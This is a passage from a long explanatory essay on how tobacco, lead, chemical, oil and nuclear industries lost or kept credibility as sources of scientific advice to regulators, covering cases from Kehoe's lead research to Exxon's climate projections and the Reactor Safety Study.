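After these revelations, regulators could learn nothing from the companies' reassurances, because the companies would say "there is no proof" whatever their laboratories found. Their expertise made matters worse, since they could not plead ignorance. Officials could also reassess projects they had taken for goodwill. The industry had run programmes against youth smoking, often with governments, and its own documents showed that the real purpose was to fight regulation. Gilmore and colleagues report that the programmes either had no effect or increased smoking among young people.

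In 1998 the companies settled lawsuits brought by the attorneys general of 46 US states and had to release millions more documents. The settlement also dissolved three industry research bodies: the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*). The Council was the committee that the companies had planned at the Plaza Hotel, and it had lasted 44 years. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in a racketeering case that the companies had fraudulently deceived the American public, and she barred them from recreating the three bodies in form or function.

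### "Clearing the Smoke"

People in Washington still listened to company scientists after the settlement. In 1999 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was fighting the companies over its authority to regulate tobacco. The agency asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, how to assess products that might be less harmful than ordinary cigarettes.

The institute usually kept companies off its committees because of their conflicts of interest. Philip Morris's lawyers telephoned the study director and learned that companies could still present evidence and that the conflict-of-interest rules did not cover reviewers of the draft. One reviewer was a lawyer from a firm that represented the industry. In January 2000 the institute invited three companies to provide scientific information, but told them that this was not an endorsement of their products or views. Tan and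 colleagues, who studied about 1,000 industry documents, found that insiders and consultants had produced most of what the companies supplied and that lawyers had vetted it carefully.

The Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001) recommended that manufacturers get approval before claiming that a product reduced exposure or risk, and that they bear the burden of proof. If they made no such claim, they could sell a new product without approval once they had disclosed its composition and certified that it was no more dangerous than similar ones. The companies were pleased with the report. But Tan and colleagues accept that the institute might have reached the same conclusions without the companies' involvement, and the rule on burden of proof doesn't favor the industry, since a regulator that needed a company's data but did not trust its word would choose the same rule.

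### What Article 5.3 requires

Governments began negotiating a tobacco treaty under the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1996, soon after researchers published the first studies of the leaked papers. The treaty, called the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, took effect in 2005. Article 5.3 requires the countries that join to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's interests.

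Guidelines on how to do this start from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health policy are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". They recommend that governments reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with tobacco companies, avoid conflicts of interest among their own officials, and give the industry no preferential treatment, even if the state owns it. These recommendations rule out almost all of Britain's dealings with the industry between 1971 and 1991.

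Under the guidelines, governments may deal with the companies when it is strictly necessary for regulating them, as long as they do so openly. Governments should also require any information the companies provide to be accurate and transparent. Gilmore and colleagues argue that officials should develop policy without the industry and, if they must consult it, do so at stages such as implementation. For instance, a ministry might ask a manufacturer how many months it needs to change its packaging, but not whether the packaging should change.

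The rule is weaker outside health ministries, where fewer officials have heard of it, and companies also work through front groups. The United States has not ratified the treaty. Between 2012 and 2021, British American Tobacco or Philip Morris International attended eight scientific events organised by the FDA and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to Matthes and colleagues.

It took proof of deception to turn distrust of tobacco companies into an international rule against working with them. Governments knew in 1953 that the companies profited from cigarettes but worked with them anyway. Gilmore and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from the companies' duty to make profits, not from tobacco itself, which implies that governments should have excluded the industry from the start. Britain did begin to replace its partnership with binding rules in 1991, before the leaks,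 partly because of European law.

### Journals, and the companies' return

Scientific institutions excluded the industry too. The American Thoracic Society's journals stopped publishing tobacco-funded research in 1995, according to Tobacco in Australia, a reference work on tobacco control. *PLOS Medicine* followed in 2010, *BMJ* and several of its sister journals in 2013, and the *European Journal of Public Health* in 2014. Some universities and research funders refuse tobacco money or won't support scientists who take it.

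Most journals still rely on peer review and on authors declaring their interests. Gilmore and colleagues consider this inadequate because a study can be technically sound and still distract from the harm tobacco does. Bero reports that industry-funded studies don't consistently use worse methods than other studies, even though their results tend to favour the sponsor. A reviewer who checks one paper at a time can't see which questions the sponsor chose not to ask. A 2017 review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal found that 76% of those by industry-affiliated authors reached conclusions that suited the industry and none reached unfavourable ones.

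The companies have returned to science with e-cigarettes and devices that heat tobacco without burning it. Matthes and colleagues identified 213 scientific events that Philip Morris International or British American Tobacco attended between 2012 and 2021, where they presented 356 posters. The companies rarely sponsored the events. In 2017 Philip Morris International set up a research foundation with close to $1 billion. The e-cigarette maker JUUL sponsored an entire issue of an academic journal, according to Truth Initiative's *How the tobacco industry is renewing its assault on science*.

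Gilmore and colleagues say that the companies use these products to claim a place in policymaking again, that their interference has increased in Britain and worldwide, and that progress against smoking has stalled. They cite data suggesting that smoking is rising among young people in Britain and adults in parts of the country. The timing is consistent with lobbying having caused the stall, but doesn't establish that it did. Britain is among the countries that apply Article 5.3 most fully, so excluding the industry has not been enough to keep smoking falling.

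### Does total exclusion shut out sound evidence?

Smokers are addicted to nicotine, but the smoke causes most of the deaths. The British psychiatrist Michael Russell made this point in *The Lancet* in 1991 and asked why governments did so little to make companies develop purer forms of nicotine. A product that delivers nicotine without smoke could save many people who can't quit, and its manufacturer will have much of the early evidence about it. Journals that refuse to publish the manufacturer's trials, and officials who ignore them, might miss a real improvement.

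The tobacco industry did not invent the idea of steering smokers towards lower risks. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* notes that after the 1964 report, the surgeon general advised smokers who would not quit to consider cigars or pipes. The paper argues for updating views on the relative risks of tobacco products.

Supporters of exclusion answer that governments have heard this argument before. Elias and Ling argue that today's case for less harmful products rests on the same four premises as Britain's failed programme. The comparison is a fair warning about the companies, but it is less useful for predicting how harmful the products will be, because e-cigarettes, unlike low-tar cigarettes, don't burn tobacco.

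The evidence need not come through the companies. The Medical Research Council funded Russell's work with public money. British doctors and anti-smoking campaigners later adopted his approach, and England began encouraging smokers to switch to e-cigarettes without making cigarette companies its advisers. Gilmore and colleagues propose taxing the industry to pay for research, which an independent body would commission. This would provide more evidence without letting companies choose the questions.

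Regulators therefore lose little evidence by keeping the companies out of policymaking, as long as they have the legal power to demand test results and the staff to check them. Journal bans are harder to defend. They keep some sound studies out of the best journals along with the bad ones. They also give companies a reason to send money through third parties, as both Gilmore's and Matthes's teams report, and readers can't discount a study for its tobacco funding if that funding is hidden.

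## Why did chemical makers lose authority over lead but keep some over ozone?

The American chemical company DuPont helped bring leaded petrol to market in the 1920s. By the 1970s it was also the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays and turned out to damage the ozone layer. In both cases the industry promised to stop selling its product if anyone showed it was dangerous.

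US regulators eventually stopped relying on the lead industry's scientists because the industry had claimed to know whether its product was harmful, and it was wrong. Governments still wanted help from CFC companies, even though those companies had resisted controls for more than a decade. Independent scientists had studied the harm from the start, so governments didn't need the companies to assess it, but they did need them to work out how to replace the chemicals.

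### Kehoe's monopoly on lead

In 1921, General Motors found that the additive tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Soon after production began, workers at all three plants that made it began to hallucinate and die. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. General Motors hired Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate.

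In May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether leaded petrol endangered the public. Scientists from Yale and Harvard feared that car exhaust would slowly spread lead everywhere, but they had few measurements. Most of the data came from the companies or from government studies they had sponsored. Kehoe promised that sales would stop at once if anyone showed an "actual hazard", but he said nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) argues that this put the burden of proof on the critics while the industry controlled most of the information the critics needed.

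A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use might cause chronic disease and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service refused to pay for more studies and, on Kehoe's advice, left them to the industry.

The industry built Kehoe a laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, except for $1 a year from the university. Until 1958 he was also medical director of Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. According to Needleman, industry provided virtually all the money for lead research for 50 years, and most of it went to Kehoe. Other researchers had no comparable data, largely because they had no funding to collect it.

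Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body because he had found it in plant workers who didn't handle the additive, and then in villagers outside Mexico City. But the workers were still exposed to lead in the plant, and the villagers cooked in lead-glazed pottery, which Kehoe knew about but thought unimportant. Lead in his chemicals, instruments and laboratory air also raised his readings.

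He also argued that lead was harmless below a threshold. In experiments that began in 1939, volunteers collected duplicates of everything they ate and drank, along with all their urine and faeces, and some did this for more than four years. The lead leaving their bodies roughly matched the lead going in, so Kehoe concluded that people could cope with ordinary exposure. He had never seen lead poisoning begin in anyone with less than 0.8 parts per million of lead in their blood, and the average American had about 0.25.

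Kehoe's experiments were painstaking, but they could not support all of his conclusions. He defined lead poisoning as an illness that a skilled doctor could detect, so staying below his threshold did not rule out subtler damage. Most of his evidence came from men who worked with lead, but he applied the same threshold to infants.

### Patterson's measurements and the 1966 hearings

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, used traces of lead to work out the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built an ultra-clean laboratory. He came to see the contamination as a sign that lead pollution was everywhere. In September 1965 he published a paper arguing that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as their preindustrial ancestors.

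Patterson and Kehoe drew opposite conclusions from the same blood lead reading of 0.25 parts per million. Kehoe judged it to be about a third of the level at which poisoning began, while Patterson judged it to be 100 times the natural level and thought Kehoe had confused typical levels with natural ones.

Caltech's *Lead*, an account of Patterson's work from October 1965, explains that he inferred the natural level from the abundance of related metals. He had not yet measured it directly, but he had firmer evidence of where the lead came from. Lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote mountain had the same mix of isotopes, variants of an element with different masses, while prehistoric lead from the ocean floor had a different one. Later work on ancient human remains and Greenland ice supported his view.

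Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field. Needleman cites a 1992 letter from Patterson, who wrote that people from Ethyl had offered him research money in return for favourable results. Patterson said that after he turned them down, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body.

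Both men testified in June 1966 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. The Surgeon General had already told the subcommittee that low exposures to lead might harm children. In the transcript, U.S. Senate's *Air Pollution Abatement* (1966), Kehoe says openly that makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for most of the research. Muskie had to press him several times before he agreed that a harmless substitute for lead would be desirable.

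When Muskie asked whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning, Kehoe replied, "Not certain about it." He then said he had more experience in the field than "anybody else alive". Needleman quotes the boast without the admission, which makes Kehoe seem more dogmatic than he was. Kehoe's openness about his funding and his support for publishing a critic's work suggest that he was sincerely biased more than dishonest.

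A week later, Patterson disputed Kehoe's claim that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased, citing data from a separate sampling network that showed a rise. He also said health agencies were violating their duty by working with the industry to decide whether its product was safe. Muskie could now compare Kehoe's evidence with data the industry had not produced.

The industry's scientists lost their standing with some institutions before others. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to study airborne lead, the Academy made Kehoe a consultant and left Patterson out. Scientists from DuPont and other companies wrote parts of the draft. The report, published in 1972, found no evidence of harm at low levels, and the industry publicised it widely. The EPA declined to base its own assessment on it because so many contributors had industry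 ties, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. When the Academy studied lead again in 1980, Patterson was on the committee.

Leaded petrol might have declined even if officials had kept believing Kehoe. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* points out that lead ruined the catalytic converters that new American cars needed from 1975. Its decline brought large health benefits. Average blood lead in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. Scientists now recognise no safe level of lead, according to the review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

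### DuPont's promise on CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules. DuPont had more than half of US production capacity for CFCs.

DuPont said it would stop making CFCs if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment, much the same promise Kehoe had made about lead in 1925. Meanwhile, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), it joined other companies in spending $3 million to $5 million on academic research, asked officials to delay regulation for two or three years, and warned that 200,000 jobs depended on CFCs. DuPont later explained that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual,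 leaving time to finish the research.

Consumer companies began dropping CFCs from aerosols in 1975, and US regulators then phased out most aerosol uses. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to fight them. The National Academy of Sciences soon cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

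In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The loss was far greater than models had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reassessed the evidence and found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. That September the company announced its support for international limits.

DuPont wanted to cap CFC production rather than cut it immediately, and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. But it supported the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that initially required the governments that signed it to halve production by the end of the century. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific group whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

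### Evidence, substitutes or profit?

Years later, DuPont told the US House of Representatives that it had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally" on the scientific consensus. One of its executives testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. *Du Pont*, a critical case study from Greenpeace, argues that the company's strategy had always been to control the market for replacements.

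Maxwell and Briscoe show why CFC replacements were attractive to DuPont. The main CFCs had become cheap commodities with thin profits. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few other companies could make them. Customers wouldn't pay those prices while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on regulation. Unlike US law, a treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals.

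The most likely explanation for DuPont's timing is that the evidence made strict rules probable and substitutes gave the company a way to profit from those rules. Profit alone doesn't explain it, because DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, when its margins on CFCs were already poor, but shelved them. Between then and 1986, the evidence and the politics both changed. The evidence wasn't enough by itself either, since scientists still disagreed in 1986 about what had caused the ozone hole. By March 1988, DuPont had already committed itself to substitutes, which made the final decision much easier.

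DuPont's support for limits was therefore less contrary to its interests than it appeared. This mattered less because governments did not have to rely on the company for evidence about the ozone layer. Aircraft measurements in 1987 had linked the ozone hole to chlorine. The lead industry had no comparable replacement product to offer, and Kehoe told Muskie that no substitute for tetraethyl lead had yet proved satisfactory.

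### Engineers on the Montreal Protocol's panels

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its controls at least every four years, with advice from panels of experts. One of these, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, has committees on uses such as refrigeration, foams and solvents. Company engineers serve on these committees alongside officials and academics. The committees assess which substitutes work, what they cost and how soon they could be ready, and governments then decide what to restrict.

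Companies that used CFCs also had different interests from those that made them. Electronics manufacturers, for example, had used a CFC to clean circuit boards. They switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. As Milgrom and Roberts's work on rival sources suggests, an adviser from an electronics company had little reason to conceal an alternative that DuPont might prefer to ignore.

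DuPont's advice still needed checking. Legislators accepted that the company knew how to make refrigerants, but they didn't let it decide which ones to allow. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone. In 1990 it told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could already meet every need. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, with an eventual ban on the most widely used one.

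### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

In 1988, the year that DuPont won praise for giving up CFCs, its own laboratory listed the dangers of another chemical in an internal report. C8, also known as PFOA, belongs to a large family of persistent chemicals called PFAS, or "forever chemicals". The manufacturer 3M made C8, and DuPont used it in producing Teflon. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, studied 39 internal documents to find out what the two companies knew:

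- **1961:** DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers even at low doses.
- **1970:** A DuPont memo stated that its laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled".
- **1979:** Two dogs died after single doses of a C8 compound.
- **1981:** DuPont had records of eight pregnancies among its workers, and two of the babies had birth defects. It moved women away from C8 but told staff that it knew of no evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at the company.

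Eight pregnancies were too few to show that C8 had caused the defects, but 3M had also found eye changes in the fetuses of exposed rats. Both findings were good reasons to tell regulators and do more research. Instead, DuPont drafted a press release in 1991 saying that C8 had no known ill effects at the levels people had encountered. As late as 2000, a West Virginia water utility that had found C8 in its supply passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's exposure guidelines protected customers. The utility still treated DuPont as an authority on C8, although DuPont's own scientists had worried about the chemical for decades.

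Gaber and colleagues' more cautious estimate is that the companies knew of the danger at least 21 years before public health researchers did. They also give a figure of 40 years, but it compares an early laboratory warning with much later proof of disease in people, and other researchers were publishing animal studies by the 1980s. The documents came from a lawyer who had sued DuPont, so they are only part of the record. They show that the companies mostly kept quiet about bad results and did less than the tobacco industry to create doubt in public.

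Companies can conceal risks by staying silent only if regulators don't know there is anything to disclose. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which DuPont helped draft in the 1970s, therefore required companies to report substantial risks. In 2004 the EPA took action against DuPont for failing to do so. The company settled for $16.45 million, including money for environmental projects. That was less than 2% of its annual revenue from products made with C8.

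### The glyphosate review

Kehoe's audience could at least find out who paid him. Readers of a review published in 2000 in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* had less information. Its named authors were three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. The review concluded that Roundup, a Monsanto weedkiller whose active ingredient is glyphosate, posed no health risk to humans.

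In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on another paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names". The employee said Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. Other researchers still continued to cite the review, which received 614 citations in all, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

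The journal retracted the review in November 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes complained. The editor, who had taken over long after 2000, said nobody had brought the matter to him before. He objected to the undisclosed writing by Monsanto staff and to the authors' reliance on the company's unpublished cancer studies when other studies existed. He also said Monsanto might have paid the authors without their disclosing it (Nestle, 2026). Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the review's acknowledgments had thanked company scientists for their help.

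The retraction shows that readers had counted one interested party as three independent experts. In Goldman's terms, if the three merely signed what Monsanto wrote, their agreement added nothing to the company's own word. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, and Bayer points out that regulators around the world have judged it safe when used as directed. Some toxicologists defend the paper, and in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call for the journal to reverse its decision. The EPA said its next assessment of glyphosate would not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

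### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has also tried to earn back trust collectively. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical associations began adopting Responsible Care, a programme whose members promise to follow codes on health, safety and the environment. The US association launched its version in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the industry had versions in 45 countries by 2000.

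King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the American programme worked by comparing the toxic pollution of members and non-members, allowing for plant size and sector. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

They attribute this to opportunism. The programme had no explicit penalties, so a company could join, share in the better reputation and change very little. Membership was therefore not reliable evidence that a company was committed to improving. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't show exactly how members would have behaved without the programme. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that chemical companies as a whole were nonetheless becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

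In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. For instance, a government regulator backs the nuclear industry's self-policing body. By 2002 the US chemical association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King says that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

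## What happened to the standing of oil companies and nuclear operators?

Exxon's scientists predicted global warming about as accurately as anyone else in the 1980s, but its executives later told the public that such predictions were unproven. The company lost credibility on climate because people doubted its honesty, not its competence. On drilling safety, the oil industry lost standing because the trade association that wrote its standards also lobbied for it. The public stopped trusting the government's nuclear regulator first, and plant operators later earned a respected role in safety by inspecting each other.

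### Exxon's climate projections

In July 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, briefed the company's top managers on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Exxon scientists later built climate models, usually with academics. In 1985 one of them co-wrote a chapter for a US Department of Energy book on the climatic effects of carbon dioxide.

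Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested how accurate the company's projections were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of these and took the other four from outside researchers.

The team compared each projection with the warming recorded up to 2019. A sound climate model can still produce a wrong projection if its author misjudged how much fossil fuel people would burn, so the team ran a second comparison that allowed for the actual build-up of greenhouse gases. Ten of the 16 projections were statistically consistent with the observed warming on the first test, and 12 were on the second. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the test and on whether related projections were counted separately. The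 projections predicted average warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from the same era.

The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no warming at all. In simplified form,

skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection / typical error of forecasting no warming).

The projections in Exxon's documents had an average skill of 67%, close to the 69% average for academic and government projections. A projection would have a skill of 67% if it missed by 0.2°C when a forecast of no warming missed by 0.6°C. The earliest projection in Exxon's documents, from 1977, was much too high.

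Nobody in 1982 could have known that the projections would prove so accurate. But Exxon's scientists gave margins of error similar to those of independent researchers, and none of them suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

### What Exxon told the public

A 1988 Exxon memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive of the newly merged ExxonMobil, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, though Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C.

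Exxon was similarly vague about when human-caused warming would be detectable. Its scientists' estimates from 1979 to 1985 centred on 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, announced in 1995 that researchers had detected it. In 2004, ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role. Exxon also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against mandatory emissions cuts during the 1990s.

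ExxonMobil says its critics quote its record selectively. They can work only from documents that have become public, and five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, so the company did not keep all its science secret. Its critics also have interests, since two of the study's researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work, according to the publication record for Supran and colleagues.

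The 2023 study is less open to the charge of selective quotation than earlier ones, because the researchers used every projection they could find and anyone can repeat their calculations. However, Supran goes too far in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) when he calls the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of Exxon's claims of innocence. It establishes what the company's scientists had worked out, but not what each executive believed.

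Officials would have done well to give Exxon's claims less weight when they served its interests. The executives' doubts were good for business and mostly wrong, whereas the company's scientists gave accurate warnings that were bad for business. As with ozone, governments had independent researchers, so they didn't need the industry to tell them about the hazard. The executives' statements may have weakened political support for action more than they misled officials about the science.

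Dozens of US cities, counties and states have since sued ExxonMobil and other oil companies. In 2022 the Philippines' Commission on Human Rights ruled that large fossil fuel producers, including ExxonMobil, had engaged in "willful obfuscation" of climate science.

### The American Petroleum Institute after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. The national commission that investigated it heard from Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, and warmly received his account of the company's safety system. ExxonMobil had improved its safety record after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989. Tillerson could be a useful witness on running a safety programme even though he was a poor one on climate models.

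The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, wrote technical standards for drilling, which the US Interior Department had often adopted as regulations. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling accepted that API had real expertise but concluded that its role as the industry's main lobbyist compromised its reliability as a standard-setter.

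Strict standards cost API's members money, and API works by consensus. One industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly expressed a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could already meet, instead of best practice. The Interior Department copied those standards along with their weaknesses. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well, and none for the pressure test that shows whether a well is sealed, though both were critical at Macondo.

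API had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required every company to show that it had a complete system for managing safety. Britain adopted a similar approach almost two decades before the United States did in 2010, and many companies drilling in the Gulf already followed it in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The gap suggests that regulation and company culture matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much API's lobbying contributed.

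API's Erik Milito replied that casting doubt on the whole industry because of one incident did a "disservice" to people committed to safety, according to Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011). This was not a strong answer, because the commission had counted 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which operators lost control of a well. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reported that API also said it was developing a safety programme for deepwater drilling.

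The commission wanted the industry to create a safety institute separate from API. The institute's staff and experts on loan from companies would audit each operator, which might then have to report its scores to its board and insurers. The government could require companies to join before they drilled on federal property. The commission also called for an independent safety authority within government, since it didn't think self-policing could replace regulation.

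Even so, the commission suggested an existing API document as a "reasonable starting point" for the institute's standards. It was willing to use API's engineering knowledge but didn't want API to decide how strict the standards should be.

### A regulator that was also a promoter

The commission took its model for the institute from the nuclear power industry. The US government had once tried to develop and promote civilian nuclear power while also regulating its safety, all through a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

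In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's Idaho site tested a small model of the system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its coolant. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break as the original coolant and never reached the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the test didn't prove that real systems would fail, but the AEC had little data to show that they would work.

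The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short official history (2010). Utilities wanted the agency to license plants faster, and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new kind of reactor. When news of the tests got out, the secrecy seemed to confirm critics' claims about the agency's priorities. Public hearings on emergency cooling began in 1972, took up 135 days, and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed.

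Distrust spread to anyone with a connection to the government. After hearing a radiation expert from a national laboratory debate a critic of the AEC, one student said the expert sounded good, "but we can't believe him. He works for the government."

Insiders who criticised the AEC, by contrast, gained credibility. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at a laboratory that the AEC funded, so their warnings went against their own interest and were especially credible. In 1969 they suggested that if everyone in the country received the maximum permitted dose of radiation, 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. People had reason to listen to them, but their estimates could still be wrong. Most radiation specialists thought the real risk was far smaller, and the AEC pointed out that the whole population could not receive the dose allowed at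 a plant's boundary.

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed reducing permissible radioactive releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. That year the agency's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles", but this didn't end the distrust either.

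The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which one critic compared to letting a fox guard a henhouse. In 1974 Congress gave development to a new energy agency and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It did so partly because of distrust, and partly because Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo, had asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, presumably more quickly.

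### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC inherited a study that the AEC had commissioned in 1972 to estimate the chance of a severe reactor accident. *Draft NRC Statement of Policy Concerning Reactor Safety Study*, a critics' account by Weiss, describes the study as a response to doubts about whether the AEC could support its safety claims scientifically. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study with help from AEC staff.

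Rasmussen's team mapped the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated how likely each was. Failures with a shared cause make such estimates difficult. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both pumps, the chance is about 11 in a million. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

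When the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study that October, it called the work "objective and meaningful". In its press release, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the annual chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion.

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary, so in 1977 the NRC asked a group under Harold Lewis of the University of California to review it. The group praised the general method but couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the study had greatly understated their margins of error. It also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary was a public statement that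 reactors were safe rather than a real summary of the study.

The NRC accepted these findings. In its policy statement of January 1979, it withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) told staff to send out the study only with a copy of the critique and not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. The NRC kept using the method, for example to compare designs.

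Press coverage was less careful about this distinction. The Science News headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) suggested that the NRC had rejected the whole study. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers the government had admitted that some of the reassurance "it had been peddling" was unfounded. The NRC was right to correct the record, but it would have had much less to retract if it had announced the uncertainties along with the numbers in 1975.

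### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, who didn't realise that the reactor was losing coolant, reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. Government and industry experts then contradicted each other about the danger.

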